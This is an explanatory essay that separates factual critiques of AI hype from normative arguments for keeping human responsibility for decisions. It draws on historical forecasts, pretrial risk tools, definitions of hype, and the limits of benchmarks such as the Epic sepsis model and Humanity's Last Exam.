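# Overstated claims about artificial intelligence and the case for keeping human responsibility

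## Two separate arguments about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. Critics have made two arguments about it since the 1960s. The factual argument is that AI's advocates claim more for it than the evidence supports. Advocates here are the people and companies that promote AI as transformative and urge its wide use; the word implies no bad faith. The normative argument, about what ought to happen, is that people should stay responsible for certain decisions however capable machines become. The same critics often make both arguments, so the two are easily confused, but they need different evidence, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

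Both arguments are older than today's AI technology. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Computers eventually did both, but decades late. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such forecasts with results and found early success followed by stagnation. Official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 also contrasted great enthusiasm with poor results, and funders cut back, as Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*. The best-known early champion of the normative argument was Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was alarmed when psychiatrists proposed using such programs on patients, as Front Porch Republic's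 *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts. Money and attention returned in the 2010s, and again after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. By November 2026 the heads of AI companies were quarrelling in public over whether society should ever hand control to machines, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* describes.

### What the systems are and what they can do

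Most of the present dispute concerns language models, which are programs that take in text and compute which words are likely to come next. Developers don't write the rules for this by hand, but collect an enormous quantity of text and adjust billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit that text well. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate as good, which makes the program able to hold a conversation or work through a problem.

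An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as searching the web or running code. Ordinary software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or somebody stops it. An agent's mistake may delete a file or send a payment before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake is text that a reader may catch.

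As of December 2026, the best of these systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

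AI performs less well on long, untidy work whose quality cannot be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a first trial in which leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between performance on such work and on tasks with checkable answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures on how OpenAI and Google staff actually use AI with influential forecasts, and concluded that the capabilities are impressive but far short of what the forecasters projected. So a critic in late 2026 can no longer plausibly say that the technology does little, and the open factual question is how far particular claims exceed what it can do.

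### The arguments step by step

The factual argument starts with an advocate's claim. In early 2025, according to TIME, the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expected their systems to do most cognitive work at least as well as people within four years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI by 2030 to resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people. The critic asks what evidence the speaker had, argues that it supports a weaker claim, and concludes that buyers and lawmakers should discount the original accordingly. These deadlines have not arrived, so nobody can yet judge whether the predictions are true, but a critic can already examine whether the speakers had grounds for their confidence. The critic's conclusion may also become outdated, since a claim that went beyond the evidence in 2025 may be well supported two years later.

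The first premise of the normative argument is that some decisions require more than a correct answer. Proponents often say they also require answerability, the duty to give reasons to the people affected and to respond when they object. The second premise is that a machine does not acquire this by becoming more accurate. The conclusion is that people should keep making these decisions, even with some loss of accuracy. Most of the disagreement is over the second premise and whether that loss is acceptable. Opponents can reply that patients and defendants want above all for the decision to be right, or that a sufficiently advanced machine could also give reasons, perhaps better ones than a tired official.

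### Why neither argument implies the other

A court could plausibly acquire a program that predicts better than its judges which offenders will commit another crime. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, analysed 758,027 decisions on whether to detain people before trial in New York City. He estimated that an algorithm would be about 20% more accurate than judges at determining whether a defendant returns to court, Courthouse News reported. In a study of pretrial release in another American city, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that a small fraction of judges did better than the algorithm and most did not, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

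The factual argument fails against a program like that, because a vendor who says it predicts better than most judges is telling the truth. That doesn't mean the program should pass sentence. A sentence also reflects how grave the wrong was and how much mercy the offender deserves, and a forecast of reoffending covers neither. Rambachan himself cautioned that the more accurate outcome would not necessarily be the better one, because that depends on what the justice system is for. Jennifer Skeem made a related point about an experiment she co-authored, in which volunteers predicted reoffending correctly 60% of the time and a risk assessment tool 89%. (The volunteers were not judges, so the gap may overstate the tool's advantage in court.) She noted, as reported in Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020), that such tools only support the court and that the judge has the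 final authority. Weizenbaum went further in a passage reprinted in *The Limits of Computation*, arguing that computers can make judicial decisions, perhaps sometimes correct ones, but should not be given that job.

Now suppose instead that the program is mediocre. To use invented numbers, the vendor advertises 95% accuracy, the true figure is 70%, and the judges in that court manage 60%. The vendor has exaggerated badly, but somebody who cares only about correct predictions still has good reason to use the program, because it is more accurate than the judges. The exaggeration is a reason to distrust the vendor, but a reason to prefer the judges would have to come from comparing their accuracy with the program's. Even if the program does worse than the judges, that objection lasts only until someone builds a better version. A critic who wants a person on the bench permanently needs a different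 argument.

Evidence about capability affects how much accuracy is lost by keeping a person in charge. If a judge and a program make equally many mistakes, keeping the judge responsible loses no accuracy. If the program makes far fewer, judges will needlessly jail more people than the program would, and wrongly release more people who go on to harm others. That does not refute the normative argument, but it makes the argument harder to hold comfortably.

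The other complication is that some versions of the normative argument depend on a factual premise. If the only reason to keep machines away from sentencing is that they cannot exercise judgement, meaning they cannot work out what matters in a particular case, then a machine that could do so would remove the reason. An argument based on who owes an explanation to whom seems much less vulnerable to technical progress, although it still has to account for the possibility of a machine that explains its decisions well.

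### Four positions and a case that fits none of them

Since the arguments are independent, a person can combine answers to them in four ways, and each combination has real adherents.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that advocates overstate AI and that people should keep responsibility. In *The AI Con* (2025), they call "AI" a marketing term and the enterprise around it a con. They also object to automated decisions on bail, loans and social benefits because of their effects on the people subject to them. GeekWire reported that they want rules that would secure accountability and let people get wrong automated decisions corrected promptly. The systems have improved a great deal since they finished the book in late 2024, so some of their factual claims need retesting, but their demand for redress does not depend on the results.

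In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he could see no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He also confirmed that a main point of his book was that there are tasks computers should not be given. He complained of exaggeration in his own day, especially when people took ELIZA for a general solution to the problem of understanding language, but his case for human responsibility did not rest on that complaint.

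Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, expects machines to surpass people and thinks people should welcome it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step case that succession is inevitable. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity or can settle how the world should run, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power. Even if all four steps are right, they establish only a forecast. Sutton's view that people should be proud of the transition is an additional claim. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he likewise moves from calling AI an inevitable next step to urging people to embrace it. Patel accepted the four steps but wanted to know what kind of change was coming before he approved of it. Sutton agreed that change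 should be voluntary rather than imposed.

The remaining combination is weak technology and a readiness to rely on it. Few people defend it in print, but it appears in sales material and in practice. Bender mentions systems whose makers claim they can tell from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal. A vendor who urges police to act on such a system's output is overstating what it can do and inviting them to hand over a decision. Bender and Hanna describe a similar case in Detroit in January 2020, when police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to a frame of security video. The detectives did not admit the error until he held the printed frame beside his face.

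| | Keep certain decisions with people | Hand them to machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Advocates overstate what AI can do** | Bender and Hanna | Vendors of weak products who urge customers to rely on them |
| **AI is, or could become, as capable as advocates say** | Weizenbaum | Sutton and others who welcome machine successors |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not fit into any one cell of the table. With Rishi Bommasani, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, which puts them at odds with Bender and Hanna. They also think that society will change more slowly than many AI executives claim, because people and organisations adapt slowly whatever the machines can do. On delegation, Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI, yet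 they regard existing institutions as a source of stability that needs reform. Their position suggests that both headings of the table are too broad. "Certain decisions" covers too much, and "what AI can do" is a different claim from "how soon it will change things", so an advocate may be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Task, decision and authority to govern

A task is work toward a goal that somebody else has set. A decision settles what will happen in a particular case, often to a particular person. Authority to govern is the standing power to make binding decisions for others, including decisions about which goals to pursue. In a bail court, estimating the chance that a defendant will fail to return is a task. Releasing or detaining that defendant is a decision. Choosing how much risk the public should bear for the sake of people who have not been convicted requires authority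 to govern, which legislatures usually claim.

Amodei drew part of this distinction in November 2026, when he denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. In the post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he separated AI running the world from AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that AI government, like autocracy, would lack legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others, even if it were more efficient. This doesn't settle the cases in between, such as decisions about bail, parole and benefits, which are more than tasks but don't individually amount to governing. According to The Straits Times, Amodei had told The New York Times in February that the aim in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" was to turn matters over to AI. That could cover anything from steering a car to choosing which patient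 gets treatment.

The factual argument applies mostly to tasks, because a task has a goal that performance can be measured against. Answerability becomes pressing when AI makes decisions, and legitimacy when it holds authority. An excellent record at one level therefore proves little about the next. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told TIME that public discussion sometimes conflates AI that supplements people with AI that supplants them. Treating success at a task as grounds for handing over a decision is one way to make that mistake.

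In practice, the levels overlap. A judge who follows the program's score in every case is no longer making the decision. An office that automates thousands of small rulings may change its policy without a vote. Hanna raised a similar worry in *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025) about a tool that two Los Angeles nonprofits bought to speed up building permits after the Eaton and Palisades fires. She said it would sidestep urban planners and the careful work that city and county staff need to do. Checking a drawing against the building code looks like a task, but a planner would normally have to answer to the neighbours for decisions about who gets to rebuild and where.

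## What makes a claim about AI an exaggeration

In the factual argument, hype means a public claim about AI that is stronger than the evidence available to the speaker supports. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, similarly counts a claim about AI as hype if neither well-designed experiments nor rigorous theory support it. Both definitions concern the speaker's grounds for the claim, so a company that announces, with no evidence, that its program detects cancer has hyped the program even if a later trial goes well.

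Blix and Glimmer's *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* instead defines hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. That is closer to everyday usage, but it means nobody can tell whether a promise about the future is hype until the outcome is known. Buyers and lawmakers have to decide before then, so the definition based on evidence is more useful.

### Hype, honest error, vagueness and fraud

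A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance, explains why, and turns out wrong has made an error but hasn't hyped anything. But the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) argues in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* that people can hype without meaning to deceive and without saying anything strictly false. One of her examples is a 2016 newspaper story about a trial that gave stem cells to eighteen stroke patients. The trial could only test safety, but the headline credited the experiment with helping a patient walk.

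Fraud involves invented evidence or deliberate falsehood. Intemann classes the blood-testing company Theranos as a fraud because it fabricated claims about what its technology could do. Thais gives an example from AI, in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test to get better figures for its marketing. Such fraud is already illegal in most places. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that ordinary law on unfair and deceptive practices also covers AI companies, so regulators don't need to wait for an AI-specific law.

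Vague claims are harder to challenge because no result would refute them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer popular one. When engineers say that a model "reasons", they may mean only that it writes out intermediate text before its answer, while the public takes them to mean that it thinks. A company can profit from the popular meaning and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects. To show that such a claim is exaggerated, a critic first has to get the speaker to say which meaning they intend.

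People can agree on the evidence for a precise claim and still disagree about whether it is enough. Intemann thinks this is unavoidable, because the standard of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. A modest test might justify advertising a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not selling it to police to identify suspects. She also distinguishes hype from alarmism, the exaggeration of risks. Luccioni and LaCroix think the two merge in AI, since a warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power. That might explain why some executives issue such warnings, but it is not evidence that the warnings are false, and some eminent researchers with nothing to sell have issued them too.

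Exaggeration is also hard to judge because the leading companies have stronger models than they release, so an executive may have evidence that outsiders lack. According to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), Bender and Hanna's practical advice on spotting hype includes asking whether critical information about how a system works is available. If it isn't, an outsider can fairly say that the public evidence does not support the claim, which is a weaker charge than calling it hype.

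### Kinds of claim and the evidence for each

Advocates make at least five kinds of claim. The examples below all concern one imaginary program that reads chest X-rays.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The program can detect pneumonia | An independent trial on images the developer has never seen |
| Reliability | It works in any hospital | Error rates in everyday use, for each type of scanner and patient |
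| Timing | It will outperform radiologists within five years | A precise outcome and deadline, and the past accuracy of the forecasting method |
| Social effect | It will make health care cheaper | Costs and patients' health in similar hospitals with and without it |
| Inevitability | Every hospital will have to adopt it | Evidence that hospitals and governments could not refuse it or limit its use |

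Evidence for one kind of claim is often weak evidence for another. Thais notes that a program trained on one hospital's images may fail in another hospital, so a claim about its capability can be true while a claim about its reliability is false. Claims about social effect are especially easy to make and hard to check. In *Consulting the Record*, the AI Now Institute calls for tangible public benefits that match the hype and the access companies want, rather than hypotheticals about curing cancer.

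Because the word "AI" covers many kinds of program, it is easier to mistake a claim about one kind for a claim about another. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 interview in which Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, expected the world to burn much more fossil fuel within four or five years, yet recommended AI to anyone who wants a sustainable future. They object that the programs most useful to climate science are mostly small predictive ones, whereas large language models are driving the construction of data centres. Huang's claim could be true of the small programs without justifying that construction.

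### What happened to the advocates' forecasts

Claims about timing leave the clearest record. The most quoted is Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found it in a text from 1960. He also found that the surrounding passage is more cautious, since Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some unstructured problem solving and face-to-face service. Even so, the forecast was badly wrong for 1980, and machines still cannot do all human work in 2026.

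*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts that in 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to "the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", but a generation later it had not been.

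Minsky may never have made an even bolder forecast that is often attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to roam the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

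The mathematician James Lighthill wrote the critical British report of 1973, in which he complained that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The historian Agar notes that people have considered his criticisms a major cause of the slowdown in research that followed, and according to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill's complaint was largely fair as a description of the field in 1973, but it was a very poor guide to what the field could eventually achieve.

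Forecasts of speech recognition failed repeatedly before the technology succeeded. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues said every year for decades that it was "a few years away", and he admits to some embarrassment about those promises. He cites a 2005 list of the years by which Bill Gates had at various times expected speech recognition to become mainstream: 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015. Natural spoken conversation with machines did arrive, but in Pieraccini's account it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

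In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that such networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, his forecast has proved partly right, because programs match specialists on some kinds of scan. But his advice was wrong, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Many radiologists use image-processing software to decide which parts of a scan need most scrutiny, which even Bender and Hanna consider sensible.

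Thais quotes Elon Musk calling self-driving "almost…a solved problem" in 2015, and Huang announcing in 2017 that "we can realize this vision" right now. Neither statement was close to true when made. But Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that by November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### What happened to the sceptics' forecasts

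Sceptics have also misjudged AI, though people quote their mistakes less often. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes how Hubert Dreyfus concluded in the 1960s that work on translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving had stagnated. Machines now do all four well. Dreyfus's position is partly defensible because he allowed that such tasks might need a different type of computer from any then available.

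Later sceptics hedged less. *On the difficulties of acquiring mathematical experience* (2013) declared the "total failure" of AI in its core promises, arguing that computers could neither translate languages nor recognise patterns. Its evidence on pattern recognition was that websites still used distorted letters to keep programs out. Within a few years both abilities were commonplace. Thais quotes a 2022 verdict that "self-driving cars are going nowhere", which now looks wrong, as does her own view in 2024 that safe and reliable ones would not arrive soon.

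In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks announced a decline that had not happened by late 2026. In November of that year, Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The same report included a Bank of England warning about the financial risks of AI borrowing. A crash may still come, but a forecast that gives no date for one can't be proved wrong.

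People who were not hostile to the field also erred by being too cautious. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he thought acquaintances were making a bad bet when they devoted their careers to AI, and that the bet succeeded more than he could have imagined.

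### What the record licenses

Famous failed forecasts are poor evidence that AI advocates have always been wrong, or that they are wrong now, partly because people select them for having failed. If half of 200 forecasts came true and a historian collected only the 20 most embarrassing failures, the collection would suggest that forecasters never succeed. Writers remember Simon's sentence because it failed so badly.

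Muehlhauser reports less selective evidence that gives a different picture, a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. The most popular answer was therefore a cautious one, even towards the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype. He concludes that the early optimism was real but that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

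Experts have also predicted some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table of predicted and actual dates. It shows that experts expected programs to write simple Python code by 2026, but programs did so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by about the middle of 2021, but that had not happened when the table appeared. Discounting everything advocates say would have made predictions about laundry more accurate but predictions about code less accurate.

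Some forecasts deserve more trust than others. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggests that this worked because chess has a widely accepted measure, whereas "machine intelligence" has none. That explanation is plausible, though a single success is weak evidence.

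*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead are too imprecise to score. Expert opinion on when human-level AI will arrive is also unstable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date in one survey series moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047.

Given this record, a listener should give little weight to a confident date for a vaguely defined achievement, whoever offers it, but should judge a forecast that extends a measured trend on its merits, even if it sounds absurd. The way to avoid the selection problem is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Open Philanthropy did this in 2019 when it commissioned a set of AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023) later checked the forecasts for bias and accuracy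 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

### The dispute over what is wrong with hype

Bender and Hanna object mainly that hype misdescribes the technology. They say it works by making people afraid of missing out, as when managers fear that competitors will overtake them or teachers fear for their students' job prospects. They also think that calling many different products "AI" makes each look cleverer than it is, so that people impressed by a chatbot will more readily accept software that decides who gets social benefits. They recommend speaking of "automation" and asking what exactly is being automated. *Research as Resistance* (2025) likewise proposes renaming technologies and discussing them separately, partly so that people can also describe the successes better.

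Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, think this approach misses the main harm, which is that hype entrenches the AI industry. It does so by concentrating money and power there, speeding the spread of AI through other sectors, and leaving the public little say over where the technology goes. They think teaching people how AI works would not change that. They recommend contestation, meaning organised efforts to undermine the legitimacy of those who spread hype and to build enough collective power to pursue alternatives. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the compatible point that the ability to create and spread hype is unevenly distributed.

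The contrast with Bender is smaller than it may appear. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), Bender answers people who accuse critics of denying that AI is real. She says her concern is largely the political economy of the industry, and she treats correcting how AI is described as a necessary step towards seeing the harms.

The political critique also applies to claims that aren't exaggerated. Even if everything a company said about its products were accurate, its statements could still attract enormous investment and rush schools and hospitals into adopting the products before voters had considered the matter. Chowdhary and colleagues would presumably still object, and they might be right. But their objection would then be about who gets to decide, which belongs to the normative argument and doesn't require evidence of exaggeration.

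Blix and Glimmer go further and argue that calling things hype can distract from real effects. Their best example is wages. An employer who tells staff that AI could replace them can hold down pay even if the program does worse work, because a cheap, mediocre substitute may be good enough, as with flat-pack furniture and fast fashion. They make a similar argument about the US government's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel over their speech. Mistakes may frighten more people into silence, so greater accuracy would not remove the harm.

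That is a good reason to do more than debunk hype, but Blix and Glimmer go too far when they call correcting it largely beside the point. The threat to replace workers is more effective when both sides believe it. If a union can show that the program fails at a third of the job, its members can bargain with more confidence. If the program is good enough to replace them, correcting the hype won't help, and they need another source of bargaining power.

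Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protests against "AI" as a single menace reinforce the companies' exaggerated picture of one autonomous and immensely powerful thing. They would prefer that people name particular systems, and they recommend public education, disclosure of costs, enforcement of existing law and new laws aimed at specific uses. They concede that research on whether AI literacy reduces panic is limited.

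Their argument works best against slogans. It works less well against campaigns with a specific target, such as a data centre's water supply, because those campaigns don't need a theory of what AI is. They also claim that policy on "AI" must fail if the word doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. Yet they report that European Union law has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted watermarks in response. Legislatures can apparently define a broad term well enough for a particular purpose.

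AI literacy and efforts to challenge AI systems are probably less opposed than their supporters suggest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examined past challenges and found that institutions often begin by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. Challengers therefore need careful records of what a system did and who built it. According to the same study, a dispute confined to technical questions may end up being argued on the institution's terms, so these records are unlikely to be enough without political pressure.

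### Whether the spread of AI is inevitable

People who believe something is inevitable may stop trying to prevent it, so claiming that it is inevitable can help make it happen. Waging Nonviolence (2026) calls resignation exactly what technology companies hope to get from their Super Bowl commercials. That would explain why advocates like the claim, but it could still be correct, so the argument for it should be tested.

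A reasonable version of the argument that AI adoption is inevitable starts from competition. AI is useful, so a company or country that gives it up will lose money or military power to others that don't. No authority can make everyone hold back together, so everyone will adopt AI and resistance is pointless. This argument works only if AI gives a large advantage in nearly every use, people lose more by abstaining than they gain, and agreements to hold back are impossible to enforce. Each condition may hold in some places, such as software development or weapons research, without holding in a primary school.

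Governments have restrained useful technologies before, so the general claim that nobody can is false. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the science was still developing, and that the treaty had regular expert panels to propose amendments. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale, which shows that restraint can be fragile when cheating is hard to detect.

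AI is quite different from all of these cases. Industry found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, and few people want a clone. AI has hundreds of millions of willing users, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. But the most powerful systems depend on enormous data centres that need land, electricity and permits. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted data centre construction. A local halt may only move construction elsewhere, but it gives governments a way to intervene.

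Some form of AI will very likely remain in wide use. How fast it spreads, and into which decisions, depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) also argues. Restrictions can also apply to some uses and not others. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 but let them keep running on city streets. A legislature could similarly allow AI in a court's filing system but forbid it to sentence defendants.

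## Test scores and performance at work

Claims about what AI can do usually rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score supports the claim only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability people take it to measure. A written driving test has good construct validity for knowledge of traffic law but poor validity for driving on ice, so a person can pass it without cheating and still skid off an icy road.

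Concluding that a model can do a job because it scored 90% on a test means assuming that the model worked out the answers itself, that the questions resemble the job, that the published result is typical, and that the workplace is like the test. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the score is accurate.

### How a high score can mislead

Language models learn from text on the web, so the questions and answers of a published test can end up in their training data. A model may then score well by reproducing those answers. To detect this, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, keep some questions private, as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) explains. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones. Even if no questions leak, developers can tune a model to a particular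 test. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, warn that higher scores from such tuning don't always carry over to real applications.

Test designers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that runs, because human marking is slow and expensive. A computer can't easily check whether another programmer will understand that program next year. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often involve other people, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good.

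Another problem is reporting the best of many attempts. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. One success is a real achievement if someone can easily recognise it, which is why AI's results in mathematics stand however many failed attempts came before. But success somewhere in ten tries is not much use to a patient who gets one diagnosis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) see the same weakness when developers submit AI-written papers to conferences, since a developer can submit many and mention only those accepted.

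### Small errors over many steps

In a long job, every step may have to succeed. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the job. If a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, the agent has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of getting 50 steps right. To finish nine such jobs out of ten, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right.

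Errors are often not independent, and then the same accuracy per step can lead to very different shares of jobs finished. In 100 jobs of 50 steps each, an agent that got every step right in 98 jobs and every step wrong in the other two would be right at 98% of steps and finish 98% of the jobs. An agent that made exactly one mistake in each job would also be right at 98% of steps but would finish none. The other assumption, that one wrong step ruins the job, fails when the agent can notice and fix its mistake. Coding agents, for example, often run a program, read the error message and try again. But an early mistake that nobody notices can make all the later steps wrong.

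*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, shows how strongly a model's errors can cluster. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 226 questions three times each and was right on about 89% of attempts. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered about 70% of the questions correctly all three times. It did so on 85%, because it kept failing the same questions, including 20 that it got wrong every time. This clustering helps users who can learn which questions not to give the model, but it makes errors harder to catch by asking again and taking the most common answer.

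### A hospital alarm in a new setting

A system can also perform worse because the setting has changed. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a program that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

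Three numbers determine how many alerts are true. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, which was about 7%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the program flags, which was 33%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not flag, which was 83%. For 1,000 hospital stays, these figures give the following result.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
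| **Sepsis** | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| **No sepsis** | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| **Total** | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, about 13%, are true. (The share is 12% with the unrounded prevalence of 6.6%, as Wong and colleagues report.) The program also misses two thirds of the patients with sepsis. False alerts outnumber true ones mainly because so few of the patients have sepsis. Even a much better program, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, would be right in only 40% of its alerts on these patients.

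One common measure of a program like Epic's is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documentation, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Epic replied that the study had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the program. That is a fair point about the number of alerts, since a hospital can choose what score triggers one, but it doesn't explain the 0.63, because the measure doesn't depend on that choice. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

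The case is old and reveals little about today's models, but the arithmetic applies to any alarm for a rare condition, including software that looks for fraud or for the faces of wanted people in a crowd.

### Two exams for language models

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Its makers wrote it because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The best model scored about 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools.

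Early scores were low partly because of how the exam was designed. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the makers tried every proposed question on leading models and discarded those the models could answer. This filtering cannot explain why later models did so much better, and the rise is far too large to be due to chance. The makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, so this forecast of rapid progress was only slightly early.

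It is less clear how a score of 74.2% relates to performance at work. Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, says that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but would not by itself show that a model can do research autonomously. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, and The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) says the exam is almost no guide for someone who works in customer service or project management. Some of the official answers are also wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers had picked questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the whole exam may have a lower error rate. But as models approach the top of the scale, a gap of a few points between them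 may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that solves one version also solves the others. The five best of the 18 models, which include Google's own, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

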